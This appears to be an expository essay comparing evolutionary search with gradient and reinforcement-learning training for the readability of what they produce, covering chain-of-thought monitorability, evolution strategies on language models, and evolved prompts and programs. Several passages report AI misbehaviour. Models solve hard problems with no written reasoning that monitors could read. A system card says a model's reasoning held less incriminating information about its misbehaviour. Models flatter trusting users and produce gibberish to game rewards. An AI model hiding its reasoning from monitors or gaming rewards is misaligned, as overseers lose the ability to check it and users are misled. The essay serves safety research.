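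These explanations can all be true of the same word. A phrase may enter the reasoning by chance and acquire a use later, because the network keeps learning from text that contains it. Useless code in evolved programs sometimes became part of an improvement in the same way. This would explain why deleting the strange passages hurts performance even though the answers that contain them are no better than the rest. This account fits Jose's two results best, but nobody has followed a single word through a training run closely enough to confirm it.

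Because of the factor p(1 − p), training hardly changes p when it is close to zero, however useful the phrase would be, since the model almost never tries it. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* is consistent with this: a small model rewarded for reasoning that was both unreadable and useful never found any, though its developer warns that a larger model might. Pretraining gives ordinary prose an advantage by making it likely from the start.

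### Reasoning that stays off the page

In 2025 people worried mainly that models' written reasoning would become strange. By late 2026 the larger change was that models could do more reasoning inside the network, without writing it down. This leaves readers no text to examine, whereas strange text at least shows them that there is something to decode.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, tracks this as *monitorability*. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and other evidence. This is broader than readability, because a chain of thought can be in flawless English and still leave out an important step.

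Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that this property might be fragile. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the things the property depends on are now weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some weakened "faster than we anticipated".

The clearest figure comes from AISI's tests of mathematics problems that models must answer without written working. AISI rated each problem's difficulty by estimating how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had tested before got beyond about 6. A good student would normally write a page or more of working for a 40-minute problem, but a monitor that reads the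 chain of thought would see none when a model solves it this way.

OpenAI's own tests of Astra support this. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card, which reports that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) reports that OpenAI said Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors did and that this was unintentional.

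### How much of this is reinforcement learning?

The best evidence on causes comes from OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues. They studied two measurable proxies for monitorability, which are how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can follow instructions about what its reasoning should look like, called controllability. If a model cannot control its reasoning even when asked to, the text is more likely to reflect how it reached its answer.

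The two turned out to have different causes. The ability to work without writing improved with pretraining and with some changes of architecture. The usual measure of pretraining is perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models built on a base with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning, and asks all the leading companies to publish the relationship between perplexity and this ability. A plausible reason for the relationship is that much human writing gives results without the working.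 To predict the number after an equals sign, a network has to have computed it by the time it gets there.

Architecture matters for readability because it determines how much computation a network can do between one token and the next. A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same layers more than once before it outputs a token. The Information reported that a new technique accounts for some of Astra's performance and may also have made its reasoning less transparent. draganover cites that report as saying Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI disputes The Information's account.

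Reinforcement learning could increase controllability, as could training on text written by other models, but the evidence here is less consistent. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that, in two families of open-weight models, control over the reasoning rose with model size but fell quickly with more training after pretraining, and also when the model thought for longer. The later study states only that reinforcement learning *can* increase control, so both results may be right for the models and amounts of training studied. Together they rule out a simple rule that more reinforcement learning always increases control or always reduces it.

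Two other studies give no reason to treat reinforcement learning as the main cause of reduced readability. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025) found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the largest scale then in use had not materially reduced monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studies how far the effects of this training on monitorability carry over to new kinds of task, and its title describes the gain as spontaneous.

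On this evidence, pretraining and architecture account for most of what changed in 2026, and reinforcement learning for smaller changes in how the remaining text reads. These effects are not fully separate, because pretraining and reinforcement learning interact. Pretraining makes a model able to solve a problem without writing out the steps, but whether it still writes them depends on what later training rewards. In the equation above, q₁ and q₀ become nearly equal once the written steps no longer help. Training then does nothing to preserve the steps, and any length penalty would remove them. Written reasoning should last longest on hard problems, where it still helps.

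OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect, but it expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable.

### Proofs that only a checker had to accept

Whether a model's products stay readable is a separate question, and formal proofs are the purest case. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before. It accepts any valid proof, however tedious or bizarre.

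Proofs found by older kinds of search vary widely in how readable they are. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years. The proof was short but consisted of dense formulas with no visible plan, and mathematicians later reworked it into forms that a person can follow. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a search program to prove that the whole numbers up to 7,825 cannot be split into two groups without one group containing three numbers for which a² + b² = c². A computer can check that proof, but at about 200 terabytes it is too long for a person to read.

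The AI proofs of 2026 have so far been largely understandable to experts. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that experts have read and understood the proof of that conjecture, which limits how far quantum computers can outdo classical ones on most inputs. Lean has also certified the proof. OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard even to solve approximately, together with a version for Lean. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, saying that the proof invents a completely new construction. She could hardly have judged that without following the main idea. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that outside researchers have re-proved OpenAI's faster method for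 multiplying matrices, which is stronger evidence of understanding than following the original proof.

These proofs were shaped by more than a checker, though. The models that found them had learned mathematics from human papers, with their lemmas, definitions and named techniques, and someone has usually given some attention to a proof's presentation before it is released for mathematicians to read. The proofs also settle famous problems, so experts are willing to spend weeks working through them. Nobody has counted the machine-checked proofs that specialists tried to follow and gave up on, or the many more that nobody has tried to read.

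The proofs do show that an unfamiliar idea can still be readable. The only symbols available to Thompson's search were the settings of a chip, whereas a proof has to be written in a language in which every term is defined. A reader may have to work hard, but everything the proof depends on is in the text.

### What changes in the weights

The mechanism is a separate matter, and it was already hard to read before reinforcement learning began. Researchers have compared the weights before and after, and the difference is small in several respects.

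One reason is how little a reward tells the network. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, so the whole run supplied at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, less than a typical photograph takes up on a phone. The model has 671 billion weights. John Schulman and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *LoRA Without Regret*, and tested what follows from it. They froze each weight matrix W and trained only a small addition to it, in the extreme case

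$$W' = W + b\,a^{\mathsf T}$$

where b is a single column of numbers and aᵀ a single row. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 this leaves 8,192 numbers to train instead of about 16.8 million. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning with this tiny addition worked as well as training all the weights.

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) compared ten models before and after several kinds of reinforcement learning. Only 5 to 30 per cent of the weights had changed, but they were spread over nearly every matrix in the network, and the changes to each matrix affected almost every direction it can represent. No single layer or component held the new ability. When they retrained the original models with all the other weights frozen, they got nearly the same results. Runs with different data or random seeds changed many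 of the same weights.

Part of this sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually store weights in a format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight must move about half that distance, 0.00006, before its stored value changes. DeepSeek's learning rate was 0.000003, which is roughly the most a weight moves in one step under the usual method. At that rate, the stored value would change only after about twenty steps in the same direction. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that rounding hides many tiny changes. They also find that reinforcement learning mostly avoids the directions in which each matrix acts most strongly, while training a model to imitate examples alters them.

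In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied base models, which had not been trained to reason at length. Without changing the models' weights, they added patterns of activity to the network as it wrote, each associated with a step such as checking a result or going back. They used a trained reasoning model to decide when to add each pattern. Intervening on 12 per cent of the tokens closed up to 91 per cent of the performance gap between the base and reasoning models. This suggests that the base models could already carry out the steps, and that much of what the reasoning models had gained was the ability to use them at the right time.

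That description is far more readable than a list of changed weights, and it names parts a person would recognise. But the tests used school and competition mathematics that leading models had long since mastered, and some of the reasoning models had learned by imitating R1's text rather than through reinforcement learning. The 91 per cent figure was the best case. Nobody has published a comparable account of a model like Astra, which does more of its computation without writing it out.

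## Evolution and gradient training compared on the same problem

Thompson's tone discriminator and a language model differ in task, material and search method, so any of these could explain a difference in how readable they are. A few experiments test the effect of the search method more directly by keeping the task or the network the same and changing the search. Most use neural networks, whose weights both evolution and gradient training can adjust.

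### A linear network that does nonlinear work

Jakob Foerster's experiment, described in OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), is the nearest thing in software to a circuit that exploits the quirks of its chip.

A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Designers normally follow each layer with a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ turn an input x into W₂(W₁x), which equals (W₂W₁)x. Since W₂W₁ is itself a matrix, the second layer adds nothing. Foerster left the nonlinear functions out of a three-layer network for recognising handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. In theory, this network could do no more than a single layer.

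Computers store numbers with limited precision, however. The common float32 format has one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The smallest positive number it can store at full precision is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸, which Foerster calls min. The next number up is only 2⁻¹⁴⁹ larger, so the gap between zero and min is about eight million times as wide as the gap just above min. Float32 can fill the gap below min with less precise numbers, but TensorFlow, which Foerster used, turns this feature off for most operations. Any positive result smaller than min then becomes zero, which programmers call underflow.

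Underflow breaks the rule that (a + b) × c equals a × c + b × c. Suppose a is 0.4 min, b is 0.5 min and c is 1/min. If the computer adds first, the sum of 0.9 min becomes zero, so the final result is zero. If it multiplies first, it gets 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The order of additions can also matter. The sum of 2.5 min, −1.6 min and min should be 1.9 min, but the computer gets min if it starts with the first two numbers and 2.5 min if it starts with the last two.

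A layer that should compute Wx + b therefore computes φ(Wx + b), where

$$\varphi(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |z| < \text{min} \\ z & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is a nonlinear function, much like the ones designers add on purpose. It normally makes no difference because the signals in a network are far larger than min. Foerster divided the signals by 2¹²⁵ inside the network and multiplied them back at the end, so a signal of 1 became twice min, and any signal smaller than 0.5 became zero.

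Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate a network's gradient, misses this effect because it applies calculus to the mathematical definition of each operation. A linear layer's output is defined to change in proportion to its input, so backpropagation treats the slope of φ as 1 everywhere, including where a small change in the signal changes nothing. Evolution strategies instead perturb the weights, run the network on the real computer and record the score, which reflects the effects of underflow.

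| Training method | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 94% | 92% |
| Evolution strategies, with tiny signals | over 99% | 96.7% |

Foerster mentions the tiny signals only for the second row, so the comparison may have changed the signal scale as well as the search method. This hardly affects the conclusion. A truly linear classifier reaches about 92 per cent on these images whatever the training method, so the extra accuracy almost certainly comes from the rounding.

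Anyone who read the program as mathematics would multiply the three matrices together and get a simpler network that gives different answers. Thompson's logic diagram was misleading in the same way. But Foerster already knew about the effect and rescaled the signals so that it mattered, and nothing suggests that a search would have found it at the normal scale. The two searches differed because evolution worked from measurements and backpropagation worked from an idealised description. If a programmer wrote φ into the gradient calculation, backpropagation could use it too.

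### How evolution strategies relate to gradients

OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) calls the method "guess and check" on a network's weights, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning guesses and checks actions. It adds that the method has very little to do with biological evolution. At each step there is one parent network with weights θ. The computer makes N copies, adds random noise to the weights of each, and measures the reward R of each copy. It then combines all the copies into one new parent, without crossover or separate lineages. If ε_i is the noise for copy i, with each entry drawn from a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the perturbations, the weights move in the direction

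$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

A network with a single weight shows why this approximates the gradient. For small σ, the reward of a perturbed copy is roughly R(θ) + σεR′(θ), where R′ is the slope. Multiplying this by ε and averaging over many copies removes the first term, because ε averages to zero, and turns the second into σR′(θ), because ε² averages to one. Dividing by σ leaves the slope. The same happens for each weight in a network with millions, but the random changes to the other weights add noise to the estimate.

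Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compared an evolution strategy's gradient estimates with the exact gradient while training a network of about 3.3 million weights on MNIST. Each estimate used 10,000 perturbed copies of the network. The estimate's correlation with the exact gradient averaged only 3.9 per cent, while two exact gradients from different random batches of images correlated at 39 per cent. Yet after 2,000 steps, the evolution strategy reached 96.99 per cent accuracy, against 98.69 per cent for ordinary gradient descent.

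Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with the exact gradient plus artificial noise, and the results accurately predicted how well evolution strategies would do with different numbers of copies. With small perturbations, evolution strategies behave much like gradient descent with a lot of noise, so there is little reason to expect them to produce a different kind of network.

Larger perturbations do make a difference. What the method really climbs is the average reward of the perturbed copies,

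$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)]$$

and Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, showed that this favours weights that tolerate perturbation. Suppose the reward near a peak is h − cx²/2, where h is the height, c the sharpness and x the distance from the top. With the parent exactly on the peak, the average over the copies is h − cσ²/2. Compare a sharp peak with h = 1 and c = 100 with a blunt one with h = 0.9 and c = 10. If σ is 0.1, the averages are 0.5 and 0.85, so the blunt peak wins. If σ is 0.01, they are 0.995 and about 0.9, and the sharp one wins.

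Researchers tested how well trained networks tolerate changes to their weights, using a simulated humanoid that learns to walk and a network of about 167,000 weights. They took ten networks from each of three methods, which were evolution strategies, a policy gradient method called TRPO, and a genetic algorithm that mutated the weights and kept the best 5 per cent. All the networks walked about equally well. The researchers then perturbed each network 1,000 times, with the noise that evolution strategies had used in training, and compared its typical score with its original score. The networks from evolution strategies held up best. Those from the genetic algorithm did worse than TRPO's, even when the researchers reduced the noise to the much lower level of the genetic algorithm's own mutations. One evolutionary method therefore ranked above the gradient method and the other below it, which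 is a good reason not to generalize about what evolution produces.

It isn't clear how tolerance of noise affects readability. Thompson suspected that this tolerance had kept the working core of his circuit small. Lehman and colleagues suggest that tolerant networks might be easier to compress, since their weights need fewer digits, but they did not test this. A network can also become tolerant by spreading each function over many weights, which would make it harder to analyze.

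### Language models trained both ways

Until 2025 most researchers assumed that random perturbation could not work on the billions of weights in a language model. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, showed that it could, and with only 30 copies per step. They ran the copies without random sampling of tokens, so any difference between two copies came from their weights. They then standardised the rewards as DeepSeek does, which gives a value Z_i for each copy, and updated the weights by

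$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where α sets the size of the step. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For instance, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The main rival was GRPO, the group-based policy gradient method that DeepSeek used for R1.

Qiu and colleagues found evolution strategies well ahead of GRPO on most of the seven models they tried. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the same evolution strategies code and found GRPO ahead in seven of eight cases. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found the two close, with evolution strategies slightly ahead if run for long enough.

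| Countdown accuracy | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Qiu and colleagues | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, Hoy and colleagues | 74.5% | 78.6% |

For the Llama model, the first two groups report similar scores for evolution strategies, but the second group's GRPO score is more than twice the first group's. For the smaller Qwen model, the second group got higher scores with both methods, and the difference was much larger for GRPO. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how well each group ran GRPO. The two methods often reach similar scores on small models and simple tasks, which at least makes it possible to ask whether they do so in the same way.

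Evolution strategies improve a model by averaging across its perturbed copies rather than picking the best one. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that during much of a training run all 30 copies scored worse than their parent, but the parent kept improving. In a space of billions of dimensions, random perturbations all have almost the same length, so they all do roughly the same amount of damage. The remaining differences between the copies still show which directions are better. Averaging across N copies preserves the useful part of the step and shrinks the random part by a factor of √N. When the researchers instead took a small step towards the single best copy, the model improved more slowly. Survival of the fittest is therefore an apt description of Thompson's search but a poor one of this search.

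### Drift in the weights

After training on the first of four tasks, the weights in Hoy and colleagues' experiment had moved 87 times as far with evolution strategies as with GRPO. They explain this as a random walk. Most directions in weight space have little effect on the task, so nothing steers the movement along them, and after T steps on a network with d weights the total distance should be about

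$$\|\Delta\theta\| \approx \alpha\sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}}$$

With their settings (α = 0.00075, d of about 4 billion, N = 30), this gives a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0, so the change is almost entirely noise. About 88 per cent of the weights hardly moved with GRPO, compared with only 2 to 4 per cent with evolution strategies.

This makes it hard to learn what training did by comparing the weights before and after, just as bloat makes a program hard to read. The working part may still be fairly easy to extract. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the performance gain came from a sparse set of the larger changes, and that most of the other changes contributed little.

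The two trained models may also have more in common than the distances suggest. Hoy and colleagues blended the models' weights in different proportions, and the blends worked about as well as the originals. The blends would probably have failed if the two methods had produced incompatible mechanisms. The result fits the idea that both methods mainly adjust abilities the base model already has.

Researchers disagree about whether the extra noise damages other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. With evolution strategies, the score fell by about 10 per cent from its best level and kept falling after the model stopped improving at Countdown, whereas with GRPO it stayed stable. Hoy and colleagues trained models on four tasks in a row. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8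 per cent with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3 with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, scores rose by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. Ba and colleagues reply that large changes in the weights need not cause forgetting, and that overfitting to small training sets better explains the earlier losses. Both studies that found losses used 200 examples per task.

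Researchers from Qiu's laboratory at the company Cognizant report the opposite of forgetting. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, counted mathematics problems that a 7-billion-weight base model could solve and the trained version no longer could. There were 24 after evolution strategies and 106 after reinforcement learning, on the same three sets of problems. They also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate is

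$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

so a model that gets one answer in ten right has a pass@1 of 0.1 and a pass@5 of 0.5. Reinforcement learning usually gave the better single answer, and evolution strategies usually did better over many. The models trained by reinforcement learning often settled on one wrong answer and repeated it. In this comparison, other teams had trained them, so the recipes differed in more than the search. But Ba and colleagues, who trained both kinds of model themselves with matched amounts of computation, saw the same pattern. In their easier setting, GRPO fell below the base model at both 16 and 32 samples in 15 of 18 comparisons.

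These results can all be right, because they measure different things. Hayes and colleagues trained and tested on mathematics, while the studies that found losses tested other subjects. Policy gradient makes successful answers more likely, which narrows the range of answers on the training task. Evolution strategies narrow it less but slightly disturb everything else the model does. Hoy and colleagues' measurements of model output support this. When they trained on Countdown alone, evolution strategies changed the answers to Countdown less than GRPO did (a divergence of 0.21 against 0.38). When they trained on mathematics, evolution strategies changed the answers about chemistry much more than GRPO did (0.62 against 0.01). These figures varied a lot from run to run.

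### Reward hacking and readability

Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for concise answers, with a score that invited hacking:

$$R = -\,|\,\text{len}(y)-\text{len}(s)\,|$$

Here y is the model's answer and s is a short correct one, such as "Red" for a question asking for a primary colour. The score compares only their lengths, so any three characters would score the same as "Red". With a weak KL penalty or none, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies reached similar scores without a KL penalty, and the models produced no such strings in any of the reported runs.

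Their explanation is that GRPO samples every token at random, which gives a model many chances to produce a bad token that happens to score well, while evolution strategies reward the average over a neighbourhood of weights, which a hack that works only at one exact setting will not raise much. Averaging would protect only against fragile hacks. A model that answers everything with three symbols could easily keep doing so after its weights change slightly. Evolution strategies also found the endless first level of Q\*bert, so the method does not prevent exploits in general. The comparison rests on one length-based score and a handful of runs, which is weak evidence that the two methods differ in kind.

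Staying close to the base model doesn't guarantee safety either. Wahi (2026) gives a small example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. A model has three possible outputs, each with probability 1/3. All are worthless, but a faulty grader awards a point for the second. One kind of training changes the probabilities to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, and another to about 0.33, 0.4 and 0.27. The first moves the model much further from the base model (a KL divergence of 0.280 against 0.013) but earns fewer undeserved points (0.15 against 0.4), because it makes the wrongly rewarded output less likely while the second makes it more likely.

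None of these studies measured how readable the models' reasoning was. The only direct observation is the meaningless symbols, which concern the answers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score whether a person could follow a chain of thought and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Applying this measure to two copies of one base model, trained by the two methods to the same accuracy, would be an inexpensive and fairly well controlled experiment, but apparently nobody has published it. A large difference after short runs would be surprising, because both copies start with the same pretrained behavior.

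Evolution strategies might be more useful for adding legibility pressure than for studying what happens without it. They need only a score, which can combine things that are awkward to optimise by gradient. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them to reward the right relationship between a model's answer to a question and its separate answer about what it knows. In principle, a developer could also include a measurement of the network's inner workings in the score.

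### Evolved instructions that state the exploit

A search can also leave a model's weights alone and change only its prompt. GEPA, introduced in 2025, evolves a pool of prompts. It takes one from the pool, runs the model with it on a few problems, and gives the transcripts and scores to a second language model, which writes a revised prompt. If the revision scores better, it joins the pool.

Researchers compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on three tasks with deliberately exploitable rewards. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and following the hint raised the reward. In the second, a model had to build chains of linked words and then criticise its own work, and honest criticism could lower its score. In the third, simulated users with a history of either trusting or doubting AI advice asked about dubious ideas, and flattering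 the trusting users raised the reward.

The evolved prompt for the third task contained the whole scheme, with instructions to check how the user generally handled information and then either debunk the idea or confirm it with professional-sounding advice. Models trained by reinforcement learning did much the same thing, but they only sometimes wrote in their chains of thought that they did not believe the user's idea, and very rarely mentioned the user's trust. Across all three tasks, the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hacking in a significant majority of cases, and did so more consistently than the chains of thought of models that hacked about as often. The researchers could also delete the sentences describing it and keep the rest of the prompt, which generally reduced the hacking and improved real performance.

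The comparison is between two different kinds of thing, a prompt and a chain of thought. The search changed the prompt, so the prompt's counterpart in reinforcement learning is the change in the weights, which nobody can read. A chain of thought is only a trace, and the researchers had picked tasks on which a model could hack without reasoning about it first. This made the traces look worse than they might on other tasks. But the comparison also shows the advantage of putting what a search has learned into words, because the exploit must then appear in the text.

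Evolved prompts are readable, but on two of the three tasks, none earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found a similar difference in the search for loopholes in rules. With the same number of attempts, only reinforcement learning found most of the known loopholes while keeping its proposals specific and feasible. A developer who evolves a prompt to preview what reinforcement learning will exploit may therefore miss some exploits.

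The effect of a prompt can also be hard to see even when the prompt is readable. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised a grader's approval of a model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by adopting the grader's favourite vocabulary, but the model became no more precise at finding defects. To a reader, the prompt would have looked like harmless advice about wording. In the GEPA comparison, researchers deleted the sentences that described a hack, but part of the hack sometimes persisted because of other innocent-looking phrases.

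GEPA's prompts are readable because a language model writes the revisions in sentences, not because the prompts evolved. Searching for prompts does not by itself ensure readable results. GCG, which uses gradients to search for prompts by swapping individual tokens, can produce strings that look random but reliably change a model's behaviour. Writing in sentences may make GEPA's prompts less effective, however. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), GEPA settled on explicit instructions to reason, 9 tokens long for one model and 64 for another. A search over short token sequences found openings that worked better, without using the correct answers. With only one GEPA run per model, luck may have played a part.

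### Programs with a language model as the mutator

The same change has transformed the evolution of programs. In Langdon's runs, crossover swapped random branches, and most of the resulting code did nothing. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, keeps the population and the scoring but has a language model write each new program. A person supplies the scoring code and the outline of a program with one function left open. FunSearch then repeats a short cycle:

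1. It draws two earlier versions of the function from the population, favouring those with high scores.
2. It puts them into a prompt in order of score and asks the language model for the next version.
3. It runs the new program, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score.

One task for FunSearch was to find the largest possible set of points in an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, such that no three points lie on a line. It found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. The program that built the set was short enough to read. The researchers noticed unexpected symmetries in some high-scoring programs for related problems, and used them to narrow the search and get better results.

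Joel Lehman and colleagues compared random mutation with mutation by a language model in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). They took a correct program that checks whether four bits contain an odd number of ones, added up to five bugs, and counted how often a single mutation repaired it. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs. A language model trained on human programmers' code changes did far better with several bugs, because it had learned which changes make sense together and could fix all the bugs in one edit.

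AlphaEvolve, a 2025 successor to FunSearch, edits whole files of code. The paper about it describes one of the few cases in which engineers chose between an evolved program and reinforcement learning for the same job, in this case assigning work to machines in Google's data centres. The evolved rule recovered on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. The engineers preferred it to a network trained by deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug and predict.

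FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are poor evidence about search without legibility pressure, because that pressure enters at several points. The language models that write their mutations learned from code that people wrote for other people, with meaningful names and comments. FunSearch also favours shorter programs when it chooses between versions with the same scores, and AlphaEvolve's users can ask a language model to grade simplicity and add the grade to the score. The two systems do show that an evolutionary search can select from a population without regard to how the programs work and still produce readable ones, if its mutations come from a source that writes readable code.

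A readable program can still produce an unreadable result. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than before. An expert can follow the program, but the multiplication method is a large table of coefficients. Published accounts also tend to show the best programs, so a count of useless code across whole populations, like Langdon's, would be a fairer comparison with random mutation.

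The source of the mutations may change as well. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained language models on 30,445 records of earlier searches from 355 optimisation tasks to make them better at proposing improvements. A model trained on search results instead of human code could gradually lose the coding conventions that make its programs readable. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Two networks that draw the same picture

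*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, gives the clearest contrast in mechanism. It compares networks that produce the same image but were found by different searches.

The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was generated by a small network that took the coordinates of a point and returned its colour. Visitors saw a page of pictures, clicked on those they liked, and got a new page of mutated offspring. They could publish a result for others to continue from. The networks started out simple and grew, because mutation occasionally added neurons or connections as well as changing weights. After many generations of selection by several users, some lineages produced recognisable pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

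Kumar and colleagues rewrote each evolved network as standard layers without changing what it computed. For each one, they then trained a second network with the same layers by gradient descent, starting from random weights, to reproduce the evolved network's picture. The two outputs looked almost identical. Since each neuron has a value at every point of the picture, the researchers could display every neuron as an image and see how the network built the final picture.

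In the evolved skull, early neurons set up a left-right symmetry, and later ones added features to it. Changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the trained network, most neurons showed irregular patterns that corresponded to no feature. The network generated the two sides of the skull separately, although they looked alike, and changing a weight usually distorted several parts of the picture at once. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network represents one thing, such as the symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesise that large networks trained by gradient descent have the same flaw, and that it harms their ability to generalise and to keep learning.

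This is the opposite of the usual expectation that evolution produces tangled networks and engineering produces orderly ones. But the two networks differed in more than their search method. The evolved network grew from a few neurons, while the gradient-trained one started with every connection in place and random weights. Rewriting the evolved network as layers left many of its weights at zero, so it was sparse. Limiting connections made networks more modular in Clune's earlier experiments and more readable in those of Gao and colleagues, and it might account for much of the order here too. The researchers also judged the order mainly by eye, on three pictures from a site with thousands.

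Selection on Picbreeder also favoured some network structures over others, even though visitors chose among offspring by their pictures and never saw the networks. If a network can change a skull's mouth separately, a mutation can open it and give the visitor an interesting new picture, whereas mutations to a tangled network for the same skull mostly produce damaged pictures. Lineages whose parts could vary separately were therefore more likely to continue. Kashtan and Alon's changing goals favoured modular circuits in a similar way. Kumar and colleagues would accept much of this, since they credit the open-ended process, in which nobody was aiming for a skull, rather than mutation itself.

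An older experiment supports them on this point. In 2011 Brian Woolley and Stanley used pictures from Picbreeder as fixed targets for the same evolutionary algorithm, selecting by similarity to the target instead of by human choice. The algorithm mostly failed to reproduce the pictures. The orderly networks therefore seem to result more from how people chose than from evolution itself. A search that rewards only a fixed result is closer to Woolley and Stanley's runs than to Picbreeder.

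Findings from networks that reproduce a single image may not apply to language models. A network that has to reproduce one image gains nothing from reusable parts, but one that predicts billions of sentences may well gain from them, and gradient descent might then find them. Kumar and colleagues answer that large models show signs of the same disorder, such as solving a problem in one form and failing at a slight variation. Those failures are real, but they could have other causes, and no one can check by displaying each neuron of a language model as a picture.

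## Theoretical arguments on why the two kinds of search may differ

No experiment has changed only the kind of search and then measured how readable the result was, so anyone who applies findings about evolved circuits to language models, or rejects the comparison, has to rely partly on theory. The proposed differences concern where the search starts, how much feedback it gets, which quirks of the hardware it can use, and how many of the working designs are readable.

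### Random bits and human text

Thompson's search began with random strings, whereas reinforcement learning begins with a language model that already writes like people do, so readable text is much more likely from the start.

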